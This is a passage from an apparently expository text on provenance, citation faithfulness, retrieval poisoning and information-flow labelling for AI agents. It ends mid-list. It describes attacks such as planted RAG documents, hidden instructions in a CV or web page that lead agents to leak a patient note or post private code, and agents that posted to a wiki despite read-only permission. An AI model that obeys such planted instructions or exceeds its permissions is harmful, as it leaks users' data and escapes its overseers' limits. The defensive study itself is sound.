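After a chain of summaries, a statement may still derive from the original source but no longer be supported by it. For example, if a report says that sales rose by 4 per cent in Europe, one summary may shorten this to "sales rose by 4 per cent", and the next may turn that into "the company is growing". A rise in European sales doesn't show that the company as a whole is growing.

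A citation can support a claim and still misreport where the answer came from. If Alex's agent takes the figure from Priya's email but cites the press report, the answer is right and the cited page supports it, but the agent didn't get the figure there. If Priya later withdrew her email, nobody looking at the citation would think to recheck the answer.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, called this post-rationalisation and found that up to 57 per cent of citations in their experiment were unfaithful in this way. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with tighter controls. They gave a model a question and five passages, and required exactly one citation per sentence. Then they copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the sentence hadn't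 cited, and ran the model again. The passage that supported the sentence stayed in the context, so there was no good reason for the citation to change.

In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After four words connecting Ledger to a Batman cartoon were added to the cartoon's plot summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, which had no other connection with him. Citations moved in this way for 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 per cent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages. The added words caused the shift, since nothing else in the context had changed.

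These rates measure how easily matching words lead the model to cite a passage, which may differ from how often ordinary citations misreport their source. The model was also small, with 7 billion parameters, and dates from 2024. Khan and Bhuyan's more general finding comes from running the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and the experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. This result makes sense, since the reward depended on the answer, not on which passage the agent cited.

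### How often citations support their claims

Support is easier to measure than influence, because an evaluator needs only the claim and the cited page. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a tool called SourceCheckup to measure support. They put 800 medical questions to seven models and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. The cited sources didn't fully support between 50 and 90 per cent of responses, depending on the model. About 30 per cent of individual statements from GPT-4o (2024) with web search lacked support. SourceCheckup uses a language model as the judge. In an early version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), the judge's verdicts agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88 per cent of the time.

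Later audits cover research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) reports citation accuracy between 40 and 80 per cent across such agents and AI search engines. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research queries. Their program extracted each claim with its citation, fetched the cited page and checked that the link worked. A judge model then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim's facts.

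For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of cited pages were on topic. The pages supported the claims much less often, from 39 per cent of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who glances at a cited page will therefore tend to overestimate how well it supports the claim.

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, by raising the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Working links and topical relevance stayed above 92 per cent. They suspect that models confuse facts from different pages as they retrieve more of them, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

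The scoring was strict. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which a human author may not have intended. It also counted facts as failures if the judge found them absent or uncertain, as well as if the page contradicted them, so many of the "unsupported" claims may be true. Other benchmarks give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one on which accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 per cent for Claude with search, and another on which the best system reached 65 per cent for citation quality. The tasks and rules differ too much for these figures to show a trend, and developers have released newer models since the tests. Still, no audit covered here justifies treating a citation as proof of support without a separate check.

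*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should make this check easy. They would link each important claim to the specific evidence behind it and record any contradictions between sources.

### Poisoned collections

The sources discussed so far have mostly been honest. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's context. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can try to plant an answer there.

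*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that an attacker could make a model give a chosen answer by adding five texts per target question to a collection of 2.68 million. Each text had to rank high enough in the search to be retrieved and then lead the model to that answer. The attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time on one standard set of questions. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), later attacks needed only one document, written as fluent encyclopaedic prose or with a chain of evidence and an authoritative tone. Kumar and Sahaym describe one that asserts that "the latest data confirms" the false answer. The attacker words the text to seem current and reliable, though no record shows that it is either.

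Most defences examine the text of the retrieved documents and remove the suspicious ones. Many report excellent results, but Kumar and Sahaym found that the tests are often too easy. The released code for *PoisonedRAG* puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted text, and a filter can learn to spot this pattern. Of 21 published evaluations, at least 8 used planted texts that contained the question, and another 5 used planted texts with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. Twelve didn't report how many clean documents the filter would wrongly remove at the setting its developers recommend.

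Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from the planted texts and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93 per cent of them. A filter called RAGuard, which they rebuilt from its published description, missed 19 per cent of the planted texts before the change and 76 per cent after it.

Comparing documents with one another is more robust against a single planted text, but an attacker can plant several. *GuardRAG* (2026) notes that coordinated false documents reinforce each other and can dominate the search results. It looks for clusters of retrieved documents with unusually similar meanings and prunes the suspicious ones. Honest documents can cluster too, for example when ten news sites reprint one announcement. *ShieldRAG* (2026) has the model answer from each document separately, then searches for further evidence on each candidate answer. This search may return evidence that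 the attacker has also planted.

Telling the model to be careful is not a reliable substitute. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a 2024 model on 100 questions from each of two question sets. With one planted passage, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35 to 61 per cent on one set and from 42 to 55 per cent on the other. Yu and colleagues found that an instruction to look for contradictions worked better, cutting the rate from 34 to 24 per cent. In the remaining cases, the model's reasoning often mentioned the contradiction, but its answer still endorsed the false claim.

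Dahal and Xiong also show how much a defence's measured effect depends on the scoring. The TrustRAG defence seemed useless on one set of questions because it removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it in 20 others. When they read those responses, they found that 16 of the 20 removals were genuine, but in 14 of the 20 introductions the model had mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it.

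### What source information adds

If the text of a document is such weak evidence, it seems natural to consider its source. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) estimates how reliable each source is and takes a weighted vote among them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) more simply multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a score for its source, so an anonymous upload can't rank first merely by repeating the question. With invented numbers, a page with a similarity of 0.9 from a source rated 0.5 scores 0.45 and ranks below a page with a similarity of 0.7 from a source rated 0.9, which scores 0.63.

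*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for a large set of documents that don't contradict one another, and uses signals such as a page's search rank to favour the more reliable ones. It is provably robust under stated assumptions, but in practice it may exclude too much. When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt its contradiction check for their own four collections, the check wrongly excluded 42 per cent of clean documents.

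Yu and colleagues' system shows the trade-off most clearly. Across five sets of questions, it reduced successful attacks from 27.5 to 2.1 per cent, but it also refused to answer 40 per cent of questions when nobody had planted anything. The undefended system answered every question and got about 53 per cent right, while the defended one got about 49 per cent right overall, so most of the refusals replaced wrong answers. Refusing this often may suit a medical assistant better than a shopping assistant.

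None of these methods handles Priya's stolen account well, because a high score for the source helps the thief. The score would have to fall quickly once someone discovered the fraud. Kumar and Sahaym found no defence in their survey that both kept a score for each source and defined how feedback should update it. They added source scores to their own filter but didn't claim that the scores detect poison. There is also little research on defending the collection itself. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 42 papers that mainly attack the collection and only four that mainly protect its integrity, record its provenance or repair it afterwards.

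Source information is therefore useful for giving less weight to unknown sources and for spotting false agreement, but there is little evidence yet that it stops a capable attacker. How a system handles untrusted material in its context is a separate decision, which includes whether to block an action based on that material.

### Retracting a source

Some false information will get through. The record then has another use, which is to find out what the information affected.

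The first sign of a problem is often a wrong answer, so investigators work backwards from it. If the program logged which passages were in the prompt, they can look for the one responsible. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) automates this search and tries to locate the exact text at fault within a passage. Other methods score each passage by how well it matched the query and how much it affected the response.

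In a simpler case, the source itself announces the error. On 5 December, Priya writes that sales rose by 1 per cent and that the 4 per cent in her email of 3 December was a mistake. A program can now follow the record forwards:

1. Mark the old paragraph as unusable from 5 December, and link it to the correction.
2. Find every step that used the paragraph, including model calls that had it in their context.
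3. Add everything those steps produced, such as answers, memory notes, messages and tool calls.
4. Find every step that used one of these items or that one of them set off, in any session, and add what it produced.
5. Repeat until the search finds nothing new.

For Alex's agent, the search might return this list:

| Item | Connection with the old figure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to Alex, 3 December | States the figure | Correct it and tell Alex |
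| Note in the agent's memory | Summarises the figure | Mark it unusable and write a new note |
| Budget request, 4 December | The agent recalled the note and used the figure | Recalculate, then amend or withdraw the request |
| Report to the outside accountant | States the figure | Send a correction |
| Reply to Marco saying that the results will come out soon | The email was in the context | Probably nothing |

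The memory note is the easiest item to miss. The agent made the budget request in a different session, where Priya's email was never in the context. Only the link from the email to the note connects them. If the agent had saved "sales growth: 4 per cent" without a source, the trail would end at the note's creation, and the agent would keep using the number. Marking the note as unusable is better than deleting it, because an auditor may want to know why the agent asked for that budget.

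The list is deliberately too long because it includes everything the old figure could have affected. A person can clear the message to Marco by reading the reply. For the budget request, the program could rerun the step with the corrected figure and see whether the amount changes. Some claims on the list may also turn out to be true. If the published accounts had independently confirmed the 4 per cent, the answer to Alex could stand with a new citation. The accounts' roots would have to be checked first, since accounts based on the same faulty workbook would not confirm the figure.

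The list can also be too short, because it misses any step that the program failed to log. If Priya never linked a workbook, a correction to it wouldn't start the search. Current agents are poorly prepared for this work. None of the memory systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed fully handles conflicts between old and new information, and no family of benchmarks in their survey fully covers recovery.

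Some effects can't be undone even with a perfect record. Alex's company can amend its own budget request, but the accountant's agent may already have copied the figure into other documents. The record shows whom to notify, but tracing the figure further is then up to the accountant.

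## How labels follow data through a language model and into memory

Tracing a figure through stored records shows where it has already gone. To stop Priya's figures before they reach Marco, each piece of text needs a label that the program can check at every step. The program also needs a rule for labelling any output the model produces from several pieces.

### The ordering of labels and the join

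The rule that agent designs use comes from Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model of secure information flow. The model has a set of labels and an ordering between them, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to". Public ⊑ secret, because treating public text as secret does no harm, but the reverse doesn't hold. Trusted ⊑ untrusted, because any action that is safe with untrusted text is also safe with trusted text. Labels higher in the ordering are more restrictive.

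The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The join of public and secret is secret, and the join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted. A program can pair the two kinds of label, from (trusted, public) at the bottom to (untrusted, secret) at the top. Some pairs are unordered, such as (trusted, secret) and (untrusted, public), where data may not flow in either direction. Their join is (untrusted, secret), so if an agent writes a memo from a payroll record labeled (trusted, secret) and a web page labeled (untrusted, public), the memo is both untrusted and secret.

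For reader sets, the smaller set is the more restrictive label. The set of all people is at the bottom of the ordering and the empty set is at the top. The join is the intersection, because a person may read a combined text only if they may read everything that went into it. Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's, so for a text made from both:

{Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

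An integrity label can also be a set, listing everyone who could have written or altered the data. Here the larger set is the more restrictive label, and the join is the union, because one dishonest writer is enough to corrupt the result:

{Priya} ⊔ {Marco} = {Priya} ∪ {Marco} = {Priya, Marco}

If the agent also uses the wiki page, the set of possible writers grows to include every employee.

A program can join labels in any order and get the same result, and joining the same label twice changes nothing. It can therefore keep one running label for the whole context and update it whenever something new arrives.

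### The tracking loop

Taint tracking means carrying labels from inputs to everything derived from them while the system runs. Costa and colleagues add it to the ordinary agent loop as follows:

1. The program labels the user's request and the developer's instructions. By default, both are trusted and public.
2. It puts them in the context and joins their labels into the context's running label.
3. It calls the model. The model's response gets the join of the context's label and the label of the tool descriptions.
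4. If the response requests a tool, the request and each of its arguments inherit the response's label.
5. A policy check compares these labels with the rules for that tool, and the program runs the tool only if the check succeeds.
6. The tool's result gets the join of the labels of the request, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Any stored data that the tool may have changed gets the same label.
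7. The program adds the result to the context, updates the running label and returns to step 3, until the model gives a final answer.

For Alex's unread mail, the reader sets develop like this:

| New item in the context | Readers of the item at its source | Readers of the whole context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alex's request | Everyone, by default | Everyone |
| Priya's email | Alex and Priya | Alex and Priya |
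| Marco's email | Alex and Marco | Alex |
| The wiki page | Every employee | Alex |

When the agent drafts a reply to Marco, the draft's reader set is {Alex}. Marco isn't in that set, so a check that compares recipients with permitted readers stops the email. The same check would stop a reply to Priya that quotes only her own figures, because Marco's email is also in the context.

In step 6, labelling what a tool changes prevents private text from losing its restriction when an agent stores it and reads it back. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with one tool that sends messages and another that reads sent messages and labels them public. If the agent sends a private message to its own user and then reads it back, the text is now labelled public. Under Costa and colleagues' rule, the stored message would keep the label of the original text.

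Step 3 is cautious because any part of the context may have influenced the response. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and concludes that, for now, a program can only assume that the output carries the labels of all its inputs. Even advice without figures, such as telling Marco to wait until Friday before ordering more stock, could depend on Priya's email.

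Programs other than language models may need the same caution. *Flowsh* (2026) tracks labels through a shell, the command line that many coding agents use to run other programs. It monitors the files and network connections that a command uses, and joins all their labels into the label of whatever the command produces.

### What the loop guarantees

Information can flow from a source to an action in two ways. In an explicit flow, the source's content reaches the action, whether copied, summarized or paraphrased. In an implicit flow, none of the content appears in the action, but the source affects which action the agent takes or whether it acts at all. Suppose Alex tells his agent to invite Marco to lunch if sales rose. The invitation doesn't mention sales, but if Marco knows about the instruction, he can tell whether sales rose by whether he is invited.

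Noninterference is the strongest common guarantee against both kinds of flow. Suppose two worlds differ only in Priya's email, which reports a rise of 4 per cent in one and a fall of 1 per cent in the other. Noninterference requires everything Marco can observe to be the same in both worlds, and the lunch invitation violates this requirement.

Explicit secrecy is weaker. It takes the steps that the agent followed in one world, carries out the same steps in the other, and compares the publicly visible results. More formally, let d₁ and d₂ be two states of the stored data, and write d₁ =L d₂ if they agree on everything public. Let g be the combined effect on the stored data of the steps that the agent took starting from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires that

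if d₁ =L d₂, then g(d₁) =L g(d₂), for every d₂.

Forwarding Priya's email to Marco fails this test because the same step would send him different figures in the two worlds. The lunch invitation passes because sending it would have the same effect in both, even though the agent would not have sent it in the second world.

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because noninterference would essentially forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects once the agent had called a tool that may read secrets. Under noninterference, Alex's agent could no longer search the web or write to an outside supplier about anything after opening his inbox. TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, makes the same compromise. Explicit secrecy also does not cover side channels such as the timing of a message or the length of a network packet.

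Costa and colleagues state only that the agent loop in this design, called FIDES, can enforce explicit secrecy, and they reject noninterference as too restrictive. Later work sometimes attributes more to the design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) says that FIDES comes with a noninterference theorem for its particular agent loop, but also notes that FIDES doesn't track secrets through control flow that depends on data.

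Implicit flows are hard to catch even in ordinary code. Garby and colleagues give an example for CaMeL, a design in which the model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. The program marks a customer as rich in a public variable, then overwrites that value in a branch that runs only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the branch, so the interpreter never raises the variable's label. The variable now reveals that the secret balance is high but is still labeled public, so the program may email it to anyone.

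A blocked run can reveal information too. If a policy check stops the program only when part of a secret has a certain value, an observer learns one bit from whether the run finishes. Most guarantees allow this leak. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside a retry loop that the tracker doesn't cover, so an attacker could repeat this and learn the whole secret one bit at a time.

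Their own solution is a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that it satisfies a form of noninterference. Because language models respond randomly, the theorem concerns the probabilities of observable results. It does not cover what someone could learn from a run that never finishes. To make the guarantee workable, the language lets a program read sensitive material in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. It also has an explicit command for endorsement, the deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Using this command leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact.

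Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in this language on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with prompt injection attacks. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks. Useful work is therefore possible under noninterference if the program separates its conversations carefully, but someone has to decide where to separate them and what to endorse.

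### Label creep

Suppose Alex asks for a summary of twenty project documents. All 500 employees may read nineteen of them, but only Alex and Priya may read the twentieth. Under the default rule, only Alex and Priya may read the summary, even if the twentieth document contributed nothing to it. If Alex then asks for a meeting agenda in the same session, only those two may read the agenda. Adding a document that only Alex and Marco may read would leave Alex as the only permitted reader.

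Label creep is the buildup of restrictions until the agent is allowed to use or send almost nothing. It happens because a join can make a label stricter but never looser. Integrity labels behave the same way. Once the agent reads one page from the public web, everything it writes afterward is labeled untrusted.

In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a basic agent completed 93 per cent of AgentDojo's chat tasks without policy checks and 20 per cent with them. Label creep explains only part of this drop. Zhong and colleagues consider many of these tasks inherently unsafe because they involve reading an untrusted website and acting on its contents. Even a perfect tracker would stop such a task or ask the user about it.

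The problem remains open. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), published in November, still calls for labelling rules that survive paraphrasing without restricting the agent too much.

### Keeping only the labels that matter

One remedy is to keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at this. The system looks for a smaller set of inputs that gives a similar response, generates the response again from only that set, and applies only those labels. If the nineteen open documents are enough for Alex's summary, the system leaves out the restricted one and every employee may read the result. In more than 85 per cent of cases in the paper's agent tests, the method improved on a baseline that asked the model to predict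 its output's label.

Searching for the smaller set takes a lot of computation. According to Zhong and colleagues, the number of combinations grows exponentially in the worst case, and even an optimised search needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of labels. They add that the method labels single responses but doesn't specify how labels should pass through later tool calls.

Their own system, RTBAS, replaces the search with a screening step before each response. It divides the context into regions, each with its own label, and a screener marks the regions that seem relevant to the next step. The program joins the labels of the marked regions and hides any region whose label is not at or below the joined label. The model writes its response from what remains. If the response requests a tool that doesn't accept the joined label, the program asks the user.

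For the reply to Marco, the screener might mark only Alex's request and Marco's email. The reply's reader set is then {Alex, Marco}. The program hides Priya's email because Marco may not read it, and the reply can go out. But the screener might also mark Priya's email, since Marco asks about sales. The reader set would then shrink to {Alex}, and Alex would have to decide whether to send the reply.

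Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a separate language model that reads the context and lists the relevant regions. The other is a small classifier that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The scores come from a small open model, so this screener also works when the main model's internals can't be accessed.

They argue that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security, because the model never sees the hidden regions. If the screener leaves out something the agent needs, the agent does worse work but doesn't leak anything. This argument holds for the text the model writes, but the screener reads everything. Its choice of regions can depend on confidential material, and an attacker could write a page designed to influence that choice. Either would be an implicit flow that the final label doesn't record.

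On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, it reduced the number of completed tasks by less than 1 per cent with the language-model screener and by 3 per cent with the classifier. Without attacks, the reductions were 10 per cent with the screener and 7.4 per cent with the classifier, and the average time for a banking task roughly doubled.

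Its labels were less accurate than these results suggest. In 37 further test cases involving private data, Zhong and colleagues checked how often the label of a tool call listed exactly the right categories of private information. The language-model screener was right 70 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 57 per cent of the time, the same as assuming that every call leaks every secret.

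#### Measuring influence in bits

RTBAS classifies each region only as relevant or not, although some relevant regions affect the output strongly and others hardly at all. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the amount of influence instead. A language model converts each word of its input into a list of numbers. GIF slightly changes the numbers for one passage and measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word shift. A large shift means the output reveals a lot about the passage.

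To calculate this, they approximate the model's behaviour near the actual prompt by a simple noisy channel, Y = AU + N. U is the random change to the passage, A describes how the output responds, and N is random noise. If τ is the variance of the changes and I is the identity matrix, the information that passes through such a channel is

½ log det(I + τAAᵀ).

In one example, an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the context.

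A computer-checked proof shows that, under certain assumptions, the score doesn't underestimate the true flow for small changes around the given prompt. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as replacing a rise in sales with a fall. Someone also has to decide how many bits of flow to allow. In tests on six open models, GIF found nearly all the harmful flows. Scores computed on a small model carried over to models up to 200 times larger, so GIF may be usable with commercial models whose internals are private.

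### Reconstructing flows after the event

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that works from the log of a finished run. For each sensitive tool call, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint looks for untrusted sources that contributed to the call.

It first compares the source with the arguments of the call, looking for a unique marker that it added to the source earlier, then for overlapping text, and then for similar meaning. In one test case, a web page contains a hidden instruction to put a confidential patient note into a research memo, "in polished analyst language". The agent's memo describes the patient's lung cancer and treatment in new words. Comparing meanings detects this leak, which a search for copied text could miss.

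If the content doesn't match, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found" and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the call. This can detect implicit flows. For instance, a poisoned search result may lead an agent to send its findings to an attacker's address instead of running code, even though the message contains none of the result's text.

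NeuroTaint also stores the chain of sources behind each item, called its lineage, so it can connect a tool call to a source from an earlier session. It then applies the same two tests to that source.

Cai and colleagues tested the system on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content was meant to reach or influence a sensitive tool call. They compared the system with a FIDES-style baseline, which treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as evidence of a flow.

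| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| F1 score | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flows found, and a perfect detector scores 1.

This large gap has several explanations besides the quality of the two methods. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for. FIDES is designed to block risky actions, so it treats every such path as dangerous as a precaution, but the benchmark counts this as a mistake whenever no content moved. The baseline also raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the 92 flows it missed. The two systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks by other researchers, which measure unsafe actions instead of flows.

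The benchmark labels each scenario by what it was designed to do, even if the agent did something else in a particular run. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini. When Cai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 instead, NeuroTaint's score fell to 0.678 and the baseline's to 0.343. Stronger models may refuse to follow an attack before it reaches a sensitive tool, and a flow that never happened then counts as one the detector missed.

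NeuroTaint audits runs after they finish, so it doesn't block anything. It could show Alex's company that Priya's figures had reached Marco, but only after Marco had them. A live version would also have to address the 13 flows that NeuroTaint missed, since a single missed flow could expose sensitive data.

### When the session ends

The program that runs an agent often keeps labels only in its own working memory. When the session ends, the labels disappear, but any text the agent saved remains.

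Suppose the agent saves the note "sales growth: 4 per cent" on Monday. On Thursday, Alex starts a new session and asks the agent to write to Marco about plans for the quarter. The new context starts as trusted and public. The agent recalls the note, which has no label. If the program treats unlabelled text as public, the policy check will let the agent send Marco the figure. A safer default is to treat such a note as untrusted and readable only by Alex, although this also restricts harmless notes.

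Credentials can spread in the same way. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that sees an administrator's credentials while fixing a database on day 1 and reuses them for an unrelated task on day 5. They observe that most benchmarks clear the agent's memory between tasks and so miss such failures.

For labels to survive, the memory store has to keep more than the text:

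| What to store with the note | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The permitted readers and possible writers | Restoring the label when the agent recalls the note |
| The sources and their dates | Finding the note after a correction, or reviewing its restrictions |
| The session, the step and the user's request | Investigating how the note came about |
| A signature over the text and the label together | Detecting changes to either |

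*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) outlines a memory entry of this kind. A memory service signs the entry, and the entry's record links it to the user's request, the tool call that produced the content and the permission to save it. If any of these links is missing, the program can set the entry aside.

The signature matters because an attacker who can edit the store may find it easier to change a label than to get past a policy check. *MemLineage* (2026) criticises NeuroTaint for leaving its stored labels without cryptographic protection, so that anyone who can write to the store undetected can relabel an entry. *PerMIT* (2026) allows no operation that changes a stored item's label in place. *Flowsh* stores each file's label beside the file in the file system and discards any label that a command tries to write. It also labels file names separately from contents, which is useful because a name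 like "Q4 sales down.xlsx" can reveal the secret on its own.

When the agent recalls a note, the program combines the note's label with the context's label, just as it does for a tool result. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) tested a system that does this across several requests. In their example, an agent saves the details of a supplier's invoice on Monday, including a bank account that an attacker has inserted. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice. The request is genuine and the agent chooses the right tool, but the money would go to the attacker. Because the account number has kept its untrusted label, the program can refuse to use it for a payment.

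Girrens and Wang tested label checks by turning AgentDojo's tasks into sequences of requests that depend on earlier results. With the checks, only 0.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. But when there were no attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent, mainly because the checks rejected plans that used untrusted results in sensitive actions. Many ordinary tasks require such plans. For example, to pay even an honest invoice, the agent has to take the account number from a document that an outsider wrote.

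A store also needs a rule for how much material shares one label. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares two options. Giving every note from a session the session's strictest label preserves every restriction, but one web excerpt then makes all the notes untrusted. Labeling each note according to only the passages it draws on keeps most notes usable, but software has to identify those passages correctly. An attacker can write text that hides which passages a note draws on, so that the note gets too lenient a label. AgentKernel accepts this risk and relies on separate operating system limits to contain the damage.

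Label creep continues in memory. Agents often combine old notes into summaries, and under the join each summary has only the readers that all its sources share. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), for instance, a derived record inherits the restrictions of all its source records. Suppose one of Alex's summaries draws on both Priya's email and Marco's, so only Alex may read it. When the company publishes its results, Priya's figures no longer need protection, but the summary keeps its label until someone changes it. The label {Alex} doesn't show which sources caused the restriction, so Alex needs a stored list of sources to see that Priya's email is no longer a reason to withhold the summary from Marco.

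## How labels decide what an agent may do

Before each tool call, the policy check compares labels with rules, then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. The rules can be elaborate, but *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes two simple ones as sufficient for most practical cases.

### Trusted actions and permitted flows

The trusted-action policy covers consequential tool calls, such as paying a bill or changing a password. The program allows such a call only if the decision to make it is based entirely on trusted data. In Costa and colleagues' basic version, the request and every argument must be labelled trusted.

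The permitted-flow policy covers calls that send data somewhere. If R is the set of people who will receive the data and S is the data's reader set, the program allows the call only if

R ⊆ S.

The reply to Marco fails because S is {Alex}. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, S would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

The 2025 GitHub attack shows how the two policies differ. Just before the employee's agent posted private code in a public comment, its context contained both that code and the stranger's issue, so the context's label was (untrusted, private).

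Either policy alone would have blocked that comment, but each allows some harm that the other would prevent. Permitted flow alone would still let the stranger get the agent to delete a branch, because deletion sends no private data to anyone. Trusted action alone would let the agent publish private code by mistake, as long as everything it had read was trusted.

A designer can require a call to satisfy both policies or only one of them:

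| What the agent has read | Where it wants to comment | Trusted action | Permitted flow | If one is enough | If both are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's issue and private code | Public repository | Fails | Fails | Blocked | Blocked |
| Only the stranger's issue | Public repository | Fails | Passes | Allowed | Blocked |
| Only private code | Public repository | Passes | Fails | Allowed | Blocked |
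| The stranger's issue and private code | The same private repository | Fails | Passes | Allowed | Blocked |

Policies for tools that send data usually allow a call if either the context is trusted or every recipient is permitted to read the data. Requiring both would prevent an agent from answering any public issue. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel allows the message if the context is trusted. Otherwise, the program looks up the channel's members and checks whether they are all in the message's reader set. If any aren't, it lists them and asks the user whether to send the message.

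The third row of the table shows the drawback of this choice. Declassification means deliberately letting data reach people its label excludes. The either-or rule permits robust declassification, which allows such a disclosure only when no untrusted data could have caused it. Costa and colleagues reason that one can then assume the disclosure is intentional. That is a strong assumption, since models misread requests even when nobody attacks them. If Alex's company labelled all internal email as trusted, the either-or rule would let the agent send Priya's figures to Marco. *Flowsh* describes a stricter setting that also applies permitted flow in trusted contexts, which may mean more approval requests.

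The program also has to recognise which calls send data. *Flowsh* counts every web request as sending data, even one that only fetches a page, because the server can store whatever the address contains. It cites a case in which OpenAI agents with permission only to read web pages posted on a public wiki.

### Hiding text from the planner

Under these policies, one email from a stranger can block every consequential action for the rest of a session. The remedy is to keep the email out of the planning model's context.

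In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner with access to tools never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to an isolated model without tools. The program stores the isolated model's answer under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The planner receives only this name, which it can use to have the program display the answer.

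FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues, hides text from the planner only when adding it would make the context's label stricter. When a tool result arrives, the program compares the label of each part with the label of the context. It stores any part that would make the context's label stricter in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the context keeps its label. In a list of emails, the planner might see the dates but find a variable name in place of each message.

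The planner can pass a variable to a tool, and the program inserts the stored text just before the call. The request and its arguments can therefore have different labels. A policy can require trusted data to determine a message's recipient but allow the body to come from a web page.

The planner can learn what a variable contains by inspecting it, which copies the text into the context and makes the context's label stricter. It can instead query the isolated model about the variable, and the answer goes into a new variable. The planner can fix the answer's type in advance, for example as yes or no, one item from a list, or free text. The software that runs the isolated model then prevents the model from producing any other type of answer.

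FIDES can record the answer's type in its label and order types by how much information they can carry:

yes-or-no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer as a basis for action but reject untrusted free text.

Costa and colleagues give an example in which a user asks the agent to read the top three emails and, if one requests a meeting, to schedule it. One email proposes Friday at 3 pm with Alice and Charlie. An ordinary agent reads the emails and calls the calendar tool, but the policy check blocks the call because the context now contains untrusted text. FIDES proceeds differently:

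1. The planner requests three emails. The program stores them in a variable and shows the planner the name `#read_emails_0`.
2. The planner asks the isolated model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and allows only yes or no. The answer goes into a second variable.
3. The planner inspects the second variable. If the answer is no, it stops here.
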